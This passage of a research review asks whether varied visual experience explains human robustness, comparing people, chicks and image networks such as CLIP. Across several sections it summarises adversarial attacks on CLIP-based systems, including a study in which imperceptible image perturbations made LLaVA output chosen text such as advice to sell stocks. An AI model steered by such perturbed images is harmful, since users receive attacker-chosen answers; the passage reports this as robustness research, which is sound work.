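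A person who has learned to see well should be able to cope with unfamiliar kinds of images, as the children in Bern did with eidolon distortions, which resemble little that a child meets in daily life. A network whose training set already contained nearly every kind of image reaches the same scores without having to cope with unfamiliar ones.

### Comparison with people on distorted images

The tests above mainly compare networks with one another. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), which earlier sections drew on, compared people with 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. The 90 observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern. The short exposure limited how much feedback in the brain could help, to make the comparison with forward-only networks fairer. People might do better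 with more time.

Humans averaged 72.3% on these sets, according to the benchmark figure that Orhan used. The table shows how some of the networks did.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 1 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
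| BiT-M (ResNet-152x2) | 14 million | 69.4% | 0.243 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |

The best networks matched or beat people on 12 of the 17 sets, which included noise, rotation, low contrast and eidolon distortions. People were still ahead on the other five, which all favour recognition by shape: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and blurred pictures.

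Noisy Student was about 10 points more accurate than people, yet its errors resembled theirs less than an ordinary ResNet-50's did. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on the five sets where people led, but not on the 12 where networks did well. On sketches, CLIP, SWSL and a few other networks trained on large datasets made errors more like people's than standard networks did. Over all 17 sets, though, even CLIP's errors were far less consistent with people's than people's errors were with one another's.

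Geirhos and colleagues think networks trained on similar images make similar mistakes because they find the same shortcuts, features that work on the training pictures but not elsewhere. In their tests on edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two quite different architectures trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68 with each other. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of it with altered textures, had an error consistency of only 0.10. The gap was much smaller on silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67). On most of the test sets, training images shaped the errors more than architecture did, as the experience hypothesis would predict.

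The learning objective made less difference. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) tested eight networks trained on ImageNet without labels. Most were as fragile and as reliant on texture as networks trained with labels, and made errors on the same pictures. Under heavy noise, three of the label-free networks called almost everything a clock, while a ResNet-50 trained with labels tended to answer "knife". People spread their mistakes more evenly across categories. SimCLR was more robust to some distortions than the other label-free networks, but the 2021 study found that networks trained with labels did just as well when their training pictures were randomly altered in the same ways.

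Dataset size was the strongest predictor of accuracy in a regression over all 52 networks. But the regression only distinguished networks trained on ImageNet from those trained on more data, so it can't show whether the number of images or their variety made the difference. Raw accuracy also partly reflects how well a network classifies images in general, which effective robustness corrects for.

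### Where data stop explaining CLIP's robustness

Geirhos and colleagues' experiments suggest that CLIP's robustness does not come from its data alone. CLIP did well on the altered pictures with a vision transformer, but they called its performance with a ResNet-50 "astonishingly poor". They concluded that the architecture and the loss work together. They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet relabelled with CLIP's answers, but this did not make it more robust.

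This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' conclusion, but they tested new photographs, objects in unusual positions, artworks and sketches, while most of Geirhos and colleagues' test sets used noise, blur and similar distortions. Web images include many artworks and unusual viewpoints but probably few pictures with phase noise or eidolon distortion. If CLIP is robust because it was trained on similar images, its training data should explain more of its success on Fang and colleagues' tests than on the distorted images.

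*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that every CLIP network it covers had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet networks on natural distribution shifts. On the benchmark's other tests, CLIP generally did not outperform comparable standard networks.

The networks in these comparisons date mostly from 2021 or earlier, and newer vision-language models may do better on many of the same datasets. Later work does not suggest that the gap with people has closed. In 2023, Wichmann and Geirhos judged neural networks "promising—but not yet adequate" as models of how people recognise objects. Klein and colleagues' 2026 results also suggest that a gap remains, and the low scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on IllusionBench are weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

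### What this means for a child's experience

Training on diverse images can give networks much of the robustness to distribution shift that earlier networks lacked, without human-like development, a body or continuous video. This supports the experience hypothesis's claim that experience matters. But it doesn't show that children become robust this way, because their experience lacks the variety that seems to have helped CLIP.

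Networks may not need as many images as CLIP's 400 million to gain effective robustness. Networks trained on YFCC-15M had it, and that dataset's 14.8 million distinct photographs are within the range of estimates for how many images a five-year-old has seen. However, these networks had low accuracy, and their photographs came from many people's lives, whereas a child sees one household and its surroundings, including the same cup and dog thousands of times.

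To test how much this difference matters, researchers could train one network on ten million headcam frames from a single family and another on ten million frames from a thousand families, with the same architecture and training method, and compare their effective robustness on ObjectNet. If the second network did much better, a child's robustness would have to come from something other than varied visual experience, such as inherited structure or the way the child moves and handles things. If the two did equally well, repeated views of a few familiar things might be enough, and the enormous variety of CLIP's training data would be one of several ways to achieve robustness.

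## Why diverse data does little against worst-case perturbations

CLIP's varied training images made it better at recognising objects in new photographs, paintings and sketches, but an attacker can still mislead it with changes that few people would notice. Varied training lowers average error on more kinds of picture, while an attacker needs to find only one harmful change within the allowed size.

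In symbols, ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

A larger or more diverse dataset changes $D$, the collection of images. The formula does not include the perturbation $\delta$, which defines worst-case error. Learning from many images might still make a network resist perturbations as a side effect, but a simple example suggests that this is unlikely.

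### A linear example

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a standard image by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the total by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight of value $i$.

Let every weight have the same size $a$, some positive and some negative. An attacker who wants to turn a cat into a dog lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. Every change pushes the total the same way. Random noise of the same size moves each value up or down by chance, so most of its effects cancel. With a limit of $\varepsilon$ per value and $d$ values, the two shifts are

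$$\text{attack: }\;\varepsilon\,a\,d\qquad\qquad\text{random noise (typical): }\;\varepsilon\,a\sqrt{d}$$

The attack moves the score $\sqrt{d}=\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$ times as far as noise that changes every value by as much as the attack does.

For example, suppose $a$ is 0.01 and a picture of a cat has a score of 1. At the usual limit of 4/255, noise typically moves the score by 0.06, so it practically never changes the answer. The attack moves it by 23.6, and could succeed by changing each value by only about a sixth of one brightness step. Noise would need about 66 steps, a quarter of the whole range, to typically move the score by 1, and even then it would cause an error on only about one such picture in six. A network can therefore be very robust to noise and have no robustness to attacks.

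Equal weights are the worst case. If only 1% of the values mattered, the ratio would fall to about 39. Real networks aren't linear, but they behave almost linearly over very small changes, where the gradient acts as the weights. Borji points out that making a visual illusion takes considerable skill, while a single step along the gradient is enough to fool a network on many images.

To see why more data would fail to produce better weights, suppose that each value tends to be a little higher or lower in cats than in dogs. For 1,000 of the values, each category's average lies 0.05 from the midpoint between the two categories, and for the other 149,528 it lies only 0.005 away. Every value also varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.25. With unlimited training pictures, the most accurate linear rule weights each value in proportion to how far its average lies from the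 midpoint.

| Rule | Average distance from an error | Shift caused by an attack at 4/255 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all the values | 10 standard deviations | 20 standard deviations | about 0% |
| Use only the 1,000 strong values | 6.3 standard deviations | 2 standard deviations | over 99.99% |

Both rules make almost no errors on unaltered pictures. Ordinary training favors the first because the weak values together are excellent evidence. However, an attacker can change each value by 0.016, which more than reverses a difference of 0.005. More training pictures only strengthen the evidence that the weak values are useful. More diverse pictures would remove any clue that works only in some places, but a faint pattern that goes with cats everywhere would remain. Borji describes a growing consensus that real networks are vulnerable for a similar reason, because they rely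 on features that predict the category well but are easy to disturb.

### Large models under attack

Researchers can check this argument on CLIP because its weights are public. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, showed that imperceptible perturbations greatly reduce its accuracy on new tasks. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, tested one of the largest CLIP networks before and after a short period of adversarial training, using two strong attacks from AutoAttack, each run for 100 steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

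| Test pictures | CLIP, unaltered | CLIP at 2/255 | CLIP at 4/255 | Adversarially trained copy, unaltered | Copy at 2/255 | Copy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.2 | 61.6 | 40.6 |
| Sketches | 59.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 41.6 | 30.9 |
| Average of 13 sets other than ImageNet | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

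Compared with earlier networks, CLIP improved most on images such as renditions and sketches. The attack removed virtually all of CLIP's correct answers on these images, using half the usual perturbation budget.

The method behind the copy is called FARE. It takes CLIP's image network $\phi_{\text{org}}$ as a fixed reference and trains a second network $\phi$ to reduce

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

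For each picture $x$, an attack finds the perturbed version $z$ whose output differs most from CLIP's original output for $x$. Training then pulls the output for $z$ back toward that original output, so it needs no labels. Schlarmann and colleagues went through ImageNet only twice, which is about 2.6 million picture presentations, compared with 12.8 billion in CLIP's original training. Each presentation needed a ten-step attack, so this took about 0.2% as much computation as the original training. At 2/255, CLIP got no answers right before this additional training and 52.4% right on ImageNet after it.

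Making the copy robust lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures, especially of subjects far from ImageNet's. Its accuracy on satellite photographs fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. An earlier method from Mao and colleagues, which attacks the match between a picture and its caption, kept more accuracy on ImageNet but lost more on most of the other test sets.

Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP's image network unchanged and inherit its weakness. LLaVA-1.5, which connects CLIP to a language model, answered 74.5% of questions correctly on one standard test with unperturbed pictures, 2.9% with perturbations of 2/255, and none with perturbations of 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA produce particular sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks. They tested six sentences on 25 pictures each and succeeded every time at 2/255. The attack took 10,000 steps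 per picture and worked much less often with 500.

Perturbations also transferred between systems. Pictures perturbed at 4/255 against OpenFlamingo, another system built on CLIP, lowered LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5, although the attacker had not used LLaVA. The score measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and it can exceed 100.

More recent measurements mostly agree. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same kind of score for LLaVA-1.5 fell from 121.3 to 12.9 at 4/255 and 6.3 at 8/255. With an image network trained by FARE, it fell from 108.7 to 67.2 and 48.6. OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, uses two newer image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which learned from larger collections than ImageNet. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites results by Wang and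 others in which an attack at 16/255 reduced OpenVLA's success rate on simulated tasks from over 95% to under 5%. That budget is four times the usual one, so the result doesn't show how the two networks would do at 4/255.

One result looks better for the newer models. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), LLaVA lost up to 36 percentage points on questions about pictures as the perturbation budget grew, while the loss for Llama 3.2 Vision levelled off at around 10 points. The difference may come from how Llama connects its image network to its language model. But levelling off is also a warning sign, because a large enough budget would let an attacker replace the picture completely. If accuracy stops falling early, either the model can answer many questions without the picture or the attack has stopped finding the best perturbations.

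Weak attacks have made CLIP look robust before. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) compares CLIP with an adversarially trained transformer. CLIP did better under a one-step attack, but when the attack continued, it eventually changed CLIP's answer to whichever category the attacker wanted. CLIP also withstood many perturbations made against other networks, which is a reason to be careful with results that rely on transfer.

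Diverse data can also create new weaknesses. CLIP learned to read from the text in its training images, so a written word can override the object it labels. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* reports that CLIP was on average about 35 points less accurate than standard networks on test sets with misleading words added to the pictures. The words are plainly visible, so this is not a small-budget attack, but few people would misidentify an object because of a label. The paper also found CLIP more vulnerable than standard networks to common optimised attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories.

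### More data in adversarial training

More data do help when the training itself includes attacks. Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the formula:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The search usually takes ten steps for each picture. In the linear example, this training would teach the classifier to ignore the weak values, because the attack reverses them in every training picture.

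Adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained networks on nested random subsets of several datasets. The networks needed significantly more images to reach any given test accuracy under attack than without an attack.

Another linear classifier shows why. Suppose all 150,528 values now have averages 0.02 from the midpoint, with the same variation of 0.25 between pictures. A learner can use the values of a single labelled picture, measured from the midpoint, as its weights. It will classify about 99% of new pictures correctly, because the random errors in its weights mostly cancel. An attack at 4/255 exploits every weight, including the wrong ones, and leaves it with almost no correct answers. A learner that averages more pictures to get better weights needs about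 180 of them to get 99% right under attack.

In this second example, ordinary data are enough to make the learner robust because a difference of 0.02 is larger than the 0.016 that the attacker can change. In the first example, most of the differences were smaller than 0.016, and no number of ordinary pictures helped. Using similar simple models, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more data can at first widen the gap between adversarially trained and standard models in accuracy on unaltered pictures. They also worked out when the gap begins to narrow.

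The additional pictures don't need labels. A network errs under attack only if it gets the unaltered picture wrong or if some perturbation changes its answer, so

$$E_\varepsilon(f)\;\le\;P\big[f(x)\neq y\big]+P\big[\exists\,\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon:\;f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big]$$

Only the first term on the right involves the correct label $y$. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses a decomposition of this kind to show, in theory and in experiments on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, that unlabelled pictures can supply most of the data needed for robustness. A child's lack of labels would therefore not be the main obstacle for the experience hypothesis. However, the second term still requires a search over $\delta$.

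RobustBench, a public leaderboard, shows what additional data have achieved on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. The usual perturbation limit is 8/255. In 2018, Madry and colleagues used only those photographs for adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs in 2019 and reached 59.5% accuracy under attack. Gowal and colleagues trained one architecture with and without additional photographs in 2020, then used generated pictures in 2021. Wang and colleagues generated better pictures in 2023. The current leader is a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

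| Training | Additional pictures | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
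| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The two rows for 2020 are the fairest comparison because only the data differ between them. The other rows also differ in network size and training method. The additional photographs raised accuracy by almost 9 points under attack and by almost 6 points on unaltered pictures.

The generators used for the last three rows were trained on CIFAR-10's photographs, so their pictures gave the networks variations on data they already had, not new experience of the world. Huber and colleagues suggest that children similarly produce additional training images by imagining and dreaming. But all the networks in these rows were trained on adversarially perturbed versions of the generated pictures.

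*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best ImageNet network on RobustBench at 62.1% accuracy under attack at 4/255 and 78.8% on unaltered pictures. Its true accuracy under attack is probably slightly lower, because it uses MeanSparse, a technique that scored 75.3% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 73.1% under a stronger attack. Bunzel also compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures, and the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures. By his count, 29 of the 30 used no additional training data, so most of the evidence that extra data help adversarial training comes from CIFAR-10's tiny pictures.

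### The limits of scale in adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures from generators of different quality, using almost every picture only once. They then fitted the loss with

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of pictures, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ are fitted numbers. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the generated pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while $E$ remains however large they become.

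With perfect generated images, accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%. Reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which the researchers estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available to them. Their record network took a little over $10^{21}$, about a billionth as many. A better training method or architecture could change the estimate, and the formula describes only one family of networks on one small dataset.

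To find out whether people would do better than 90%, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had got wrong. On average, they got about 64% right, around 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 right, average human accuracy would be 90.5%. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, got 44% of the attacked pictures right.

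The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had left no recognisable object of the original category. In 39% of these, the picture had come to look like another category, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

The human figure probably overstates worst-case robustness, because the attack targeted the network and not the three people. It is also rough, since the raters came from the research team and misread some of the tiny pictures even without an attack. Still, the agreement between the two plateaus suggests that part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Using the human figure instead of 100% as the benchmark also narrows the gap between people and networks at 8/255 to about 17 points.

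The best network trained on 300 million generated pictures of only ten categories, which is more than the 200 to 250 million fixations that a five-year-old has made. In all of these results, additional pictures brought robustness against attacks only when combined with worst-case training. Ordinary training on 400 million varied images left CLIP at 0.0%, while adversarial training on 50,000 photographs got a network to 57%. Nothing in a child's surroundings obviously does the equivalent, which would be to find, for each view, the small change most likely to mislead the child at that moment and let the child learn from it.

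### Hard cases in natural experience

A defender of the experience hypothesis could reply that natural experience includes many hard cases. Children see objects through dirty windows, in glare, in poor light and half hidden behind furniture, and they often find out what the objects were. Learning most from the hardest views would be a kind of worst-case training.

Suppose that, in the linear example, a learner receives a billion random perturbations of a picture, all within the same budget, and learns only from the worst one. That perturbation moves the score about 6 times as far as a typical one, while the attack moves it 388 times as far. Selecting the hardest of many views is therefore a poor substitute for searching with a gradient. The figure of 6 doesn't apply directly to natural changes, which aren't random noise, but shadows and dirty windows don't tend to line up with a particular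 viewer's weights either. Camouflage is closer to an attack because natural selection shapes it against predators' eyes, but this takes many generations and involves large changes.

Networks trained on chosen hard cases also tend to learn only those cases. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, further trained copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures, half of which they had covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The copies then handled patterns of a different structure, but not patterns in new colours. This resembles the earlier finding that training on one type of distortion helps little with others. Six people shown pictures with one of these patterns recognised more than 93% of the objects even at the strongest setting.

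The reply is stronger if the learner itself searches for worst-case changes. Zhai and colleagues' result means that a brain could in principle use any view, labelled or not, if it could find the changes its own responses are most sensitive to. FARE shows that brief adversarial training can be enough for a network that already has good features. The staged-vision networks, which learned first from blurred and low-contrast images, gained some resistance without any search, though only at a budget of a quarter of a brightness step. No one knows whether brains do anything similar to adversarial training.

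### Larger scale

The other reply is that networks trained on natural images have not yet received enough of them. Zimmerli and colleagues provide the widest comparison of scale. They tested 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and counted how often a change to a picture turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The rate fell slowly with the number of training images $n$:

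$$\text{rate}=55.53-3.16\log_{10} n\quad\text{(per cent)}$$

Each tenfold increase in training images came with a drop of about 3 points in the rate. Over the whole range, the rate fell from about 36% to 23%, and if the trend continued, it would reach 10% at around 260 trillion images. Some of this small gain is due to network size, because networks trained on more images also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in parameters came with a drop of 13 points.

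Choosing images carefully seemed to matter more than collecting more of them. The best network, the largest version of DINOv2, had a rate of 10.3%. SigLIP networks trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not beat it.

Zimmerli and colleagues call their changes attacks, but in this report's terms they are corruptions and distribution shifts. They include noise, geometric patterns, added objects, blur and artistic renditions, and none uses the network's gradients. The trend therefore supports the idea that scale slowly improves robustness to natural changes. It doesn't show what would happen under an optimised attack, and CLIP's 0.0% is no evidence that 400 million images had begun to help.

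Two networks that both get nothing right at 2/255 may still differ a lot at a tenth of that size, so a score of zero could hide some progress. Researchers could settle this by training one architecture on one million, ten million, 100 million and a billion varied images and measuring the smallest perturbation that fools each network on a typical picture. In the linear example, that size would hardly change, because ordinary training would still produce the same rule. If it grew steadily with the number of images in the real networks, researchers could extrapolate the trend. Outsiders can't run this test on the largest commercial models of 2026, because the developers don't publish the weights.

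## The same experience given to different architectures

The experience hypothesis also implies that people's robustness does not come from how the brain is built. Researchers can test this by giving the same images to networks with different architectures, or different images to the same architecture, and comparing how much the results change. Earlier sections included evidence for and against the hypothesis. Lu and colleagues' visual diet raised shape bias in all nine architectures they tried, as the hypothesis predicts. But CLIP handled distorted pictures well when its image network was a vision transformer and poorly when it was a ResNet-50.

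### Similarity to the visual cortex

The broadest comparisons of architectures measure how closely networks resemble the brain, not how robust they are. A common method, representational similarity analysis, compares the responses to every pair of images in a set:

$$D_{ij}=1-\text{corr}\big(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x_i)$ is the list of responses to image $i$, either from a network's units or from small regions of a brain scan, and $D_{ij}$ is large when images $i$ and $j$ produce very different responses. A network resembles a brain area if its $D$ values rise and fall with the brain area's. With 36 images there are 630 pairs.

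Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 convolutional networks with scans of human brains. Some networks fully captured how the early visual areas represent real objects, but none fully captured how the higher areas represent them. For artificial objects, no network fully captured the representations at either level. The results were similar across architectures and types of training, and with or without recurrent connections, which feed signals back into earlier processing.

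*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or directions of variation, in the responses of networks with different architectures, tasks and training images. Many dimensions appeared in all kinds of networks, and these shared dimensions were the most similar to the brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

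These findings suggest that architecture matters little, but also that training images and tasks matter less than the experience hypothesis requires. The causes of a good match to the brain are also hard to separate. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse deep neural networks all predict human inferior temporal cortex well, after training and fitting*, list architecture, training and the fitting of a network's features to brain data as possible sources. Fitting can hide differences between networks because it gives more weight to whichever features match the brain.

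A network's similarity to the brain is weak evidence of its resistance to attacks. Researchers compute $D$ from responses to unaltered images, but an attack depends on how those responses change when the images are altered slightly. If fewer than ten dimensions account for most of a network's similarity to the brain, two networks could match the brain equally well even though one is vulnerable to attacks that exploit its hundreds of other dimensions.

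### Networks raised in a chick's chamber

Chick experiments allow much better control over experience. As described earlier, chicks raised with a single virtual object recognised it from new viewpoints. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, recreated the chicks' chamber in a video game engine. A virtual agent moved around the chamber, turned its head and recorded ten images a second, each 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers collected 80,000 images for each of the four rearing conditions and trained networks on them without labels.

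The networks differed in how much image structure was built into them before training. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so once it learns to detect a pattern on the left of an image, it can also detect it on the right. A vision transformer does not have this built in and must learn how the patches of an image relate to one another. Many researchers therefore expect transformers to need far more data than convolutional networks or brains.

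The transformers and convolutional networks both learned to give similar outputs for frames within a 300-millisecond window, and the training used no artificial alterations. The researchers then fitted a linear probe to tell the chick's object from the unfamiliar one, usually on 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, and tested it on the remaining range. The transformers did as well as the chicks or better, though the smallest transformer did worse than the others. The convolutional networks beat the transformers by 7.3%, which may be due to the convolutional networks' built-in assumptions. The convolutional networks also beat VideoMAE, a masked autoencoder for video, by 19.6%, but VideoMAE also had a different learning objective.

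Pandey and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this performance came from learning by testing convolutional networks before training, with only the probe fitted, and again after training on the simulated chamber. Chance performance was 50%.

| Convolutional network | Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | Matching neighbouring frames | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
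| 34 layers | SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 34-layer network with random weights was 26 points above chance, so much of its performance came from its architecture. The 10-layer network started lower but learned more and performed better in the end. On this task, at least, built-in structure and experience could partly replace each other. Transformers started at about the same level regardless of size and still learned the task.

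The networks also tended to do worse on the same viewpoints as the chicks. For all but the smallest transformer, the pattern of success over the 12 ranges matched the average chick's about as closely as one chick's pattern matched another's. Wood had first concluded that newborn brains contain machinery for recognising objects across viewpoints. His group now argues that a general ability to learn from changes over time is enough.

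This conclusion depends on what the researchers matched. The networks were trained on recordings of the chicks' surroundings, not the exact images any chick saw, and unlike the chicks, they could not choose where to look. The amount of experience also differed. If a brain learns from a new image every 100 milliseconds and a chick sleeps half the time, the chick receives about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in its first week. The transformers had only 80,000 distinct images but went through them 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations, more than twice the chick's total for the first week.

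The networks had another advantage, because the probe was trained on labelled pictures of both objects. To remove it, the 2024 study trained a decoder to reconstruct images of the familiar object only. A network was counted as recognising whichever test object it reconstructed with less error. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers reconstructed the familiar object significantly better, so the result does not depend entirely on labels.

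A moving viewer gets thousands of different views of a single object, so learning from one object can still involve a lot of input. The convolutional network's accuracy kept improving until about 20,000 images. When the researchers trained the same models on adults' headcam video instead, seven of the 11 did better, two did worse and two were about the same. The differences were modest, and the researchers called the overall performance similar. But a test with two objects can hardly show the benefits of seeing thousands of kinds of objects, as CLIP did.

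Experience clearly matters for the chicks themselves. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* (2024), some chicks grew up with a virtual object that had surfaces and others with a line drawing without surfaces. Across three experiments, chicks recognised the objects with surfaces but not the line drawings. Since the chicks inherit much the same brain structure, this difference comes from what they saw. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) extends the simulated-chamber experiments to shape, where chicks had provided the strongest evidence that perception is innate.

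All of the network results concern changes of viewpoint. The 2023 and 2024 studies did not test the networks on noise, blur or adversarial attacks, so their support for the claim that experience can replace some built-in structure is limited to one kind of natural change.

### A simulated visual cortex in front of a network

The opposite experiment keeps the training images and changes the network. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, replaced the first stage of convolutional networks with a model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Neurons in V1 respond to edges and stripes of a particular orientation, width and position. A standard model of such a neuron is a Gabor filter, a striped pattern that fades towards its edges:

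$$g(u,v)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2}-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\Big)\cos(2\pi f u+\varphi)$$

The coordinate $u$ runs across the stripes and $v$ runs along them, $f$ sets how fine the stripes are, $\varphi$ shifts them sideways, and $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ set the size of the patch. The researchers chose these values to match measurements from primates and kept them fixed, so training changed only the later layers.

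The front end also adds noise that imitates real neurons, whose spike counts vary from one viewing to the next with a variance about equal to their average. A neuron that averages four spikes therefore typically varies by two, and one that averages 100 varies by ten.

Dapello and colleagues trained these networks, called VOneNets, on ImageNet. On a benchmark that combined white-box attacks with image corruptions, they scored 18% higher than the same networks without the front end and 3% higher than the best existing methods. The score mixes average error with worst-case error. According to the review summary from NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, the networks are more robust to white-box attacks but only marginally more robust to image distortions.

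Part of the gain under attack depended on small attack budgets. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, report that Dapello and colleagues used attacks at one sixteenth of the standard strength. That is half a brightness step if the standard is 8/255, as on CIFAR-10, or a quarter of a step if it is 4/255, as is usual on ImageNet. Su and Kempe retested the V1 front end on CIFAR-10 at the full 8/255, using a small network with three convolutional layers. They also tested a scattering transform in place of the front end. This is a fixed set of wave-like filters at several scales, derived from mathematics and using no monkey data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

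| Network | Unaltered | One-step attack | 20 steps of projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end, neuron-like noise | 58.7 | 18.1 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| V1 front end, no noise | 64.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Scattering transform, uniform noise | 46.1 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Scattering transform, no noise | 76.4 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, no front end | 58.1 | 33.9 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

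With the V1 front end, the network got 9.5% right under a projected gradient descent attack, slightly less than the 10% expected from random guessing. An adversarially trained network got 31.5% right, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered pictures. Without noise, neither front end offered meaningful protection.

AutoAttack seems to favour the V1 network over the adversarially trained one, but this is misleading. AutoAttack is usually the stronger test, as it was for the adversarially trained network. Noise makes the gradient different every time the attacker computes it, which can send an attack in unhelpful directions. An attacker can reduce this problem by averaging over $K$ runs with different noise $\eta_k$:

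$$\hat g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(x,\eta_k),y\big)$$

Worst-case accuracy can be no higher than accuracy under the most successful attack, so it is at most about 9.5% for the V1 network and at most 24.8% for the scattering network, regardless of the AutoAttack results.

These results are evidence against the strict version of the experience hypothesis, because changing the network's structure changed its robustness while the training pictures stayed the same. They don't show that V1's particular structure makes people robust. A mathematical front end that doesn't imitate neurons did better, though its noise lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 30 points. The V1 front end's best results also came at about the same tiny budget at which Lu and colleagues' visual diet helped. Both structure and experience have produced gains at that budget, but nobody has compared them in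 the same networks.

### Adding the retina and the thalamus

Visual signals pass through the retina and a relay station in the thalamus before they reach V1. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) added a model of these earlier stages. The model first converts brightness into local contrast, then applies filters that subtract the light in the surrounding region from the light at the centre. One of its four channels also divides its response by the nearby contrast.

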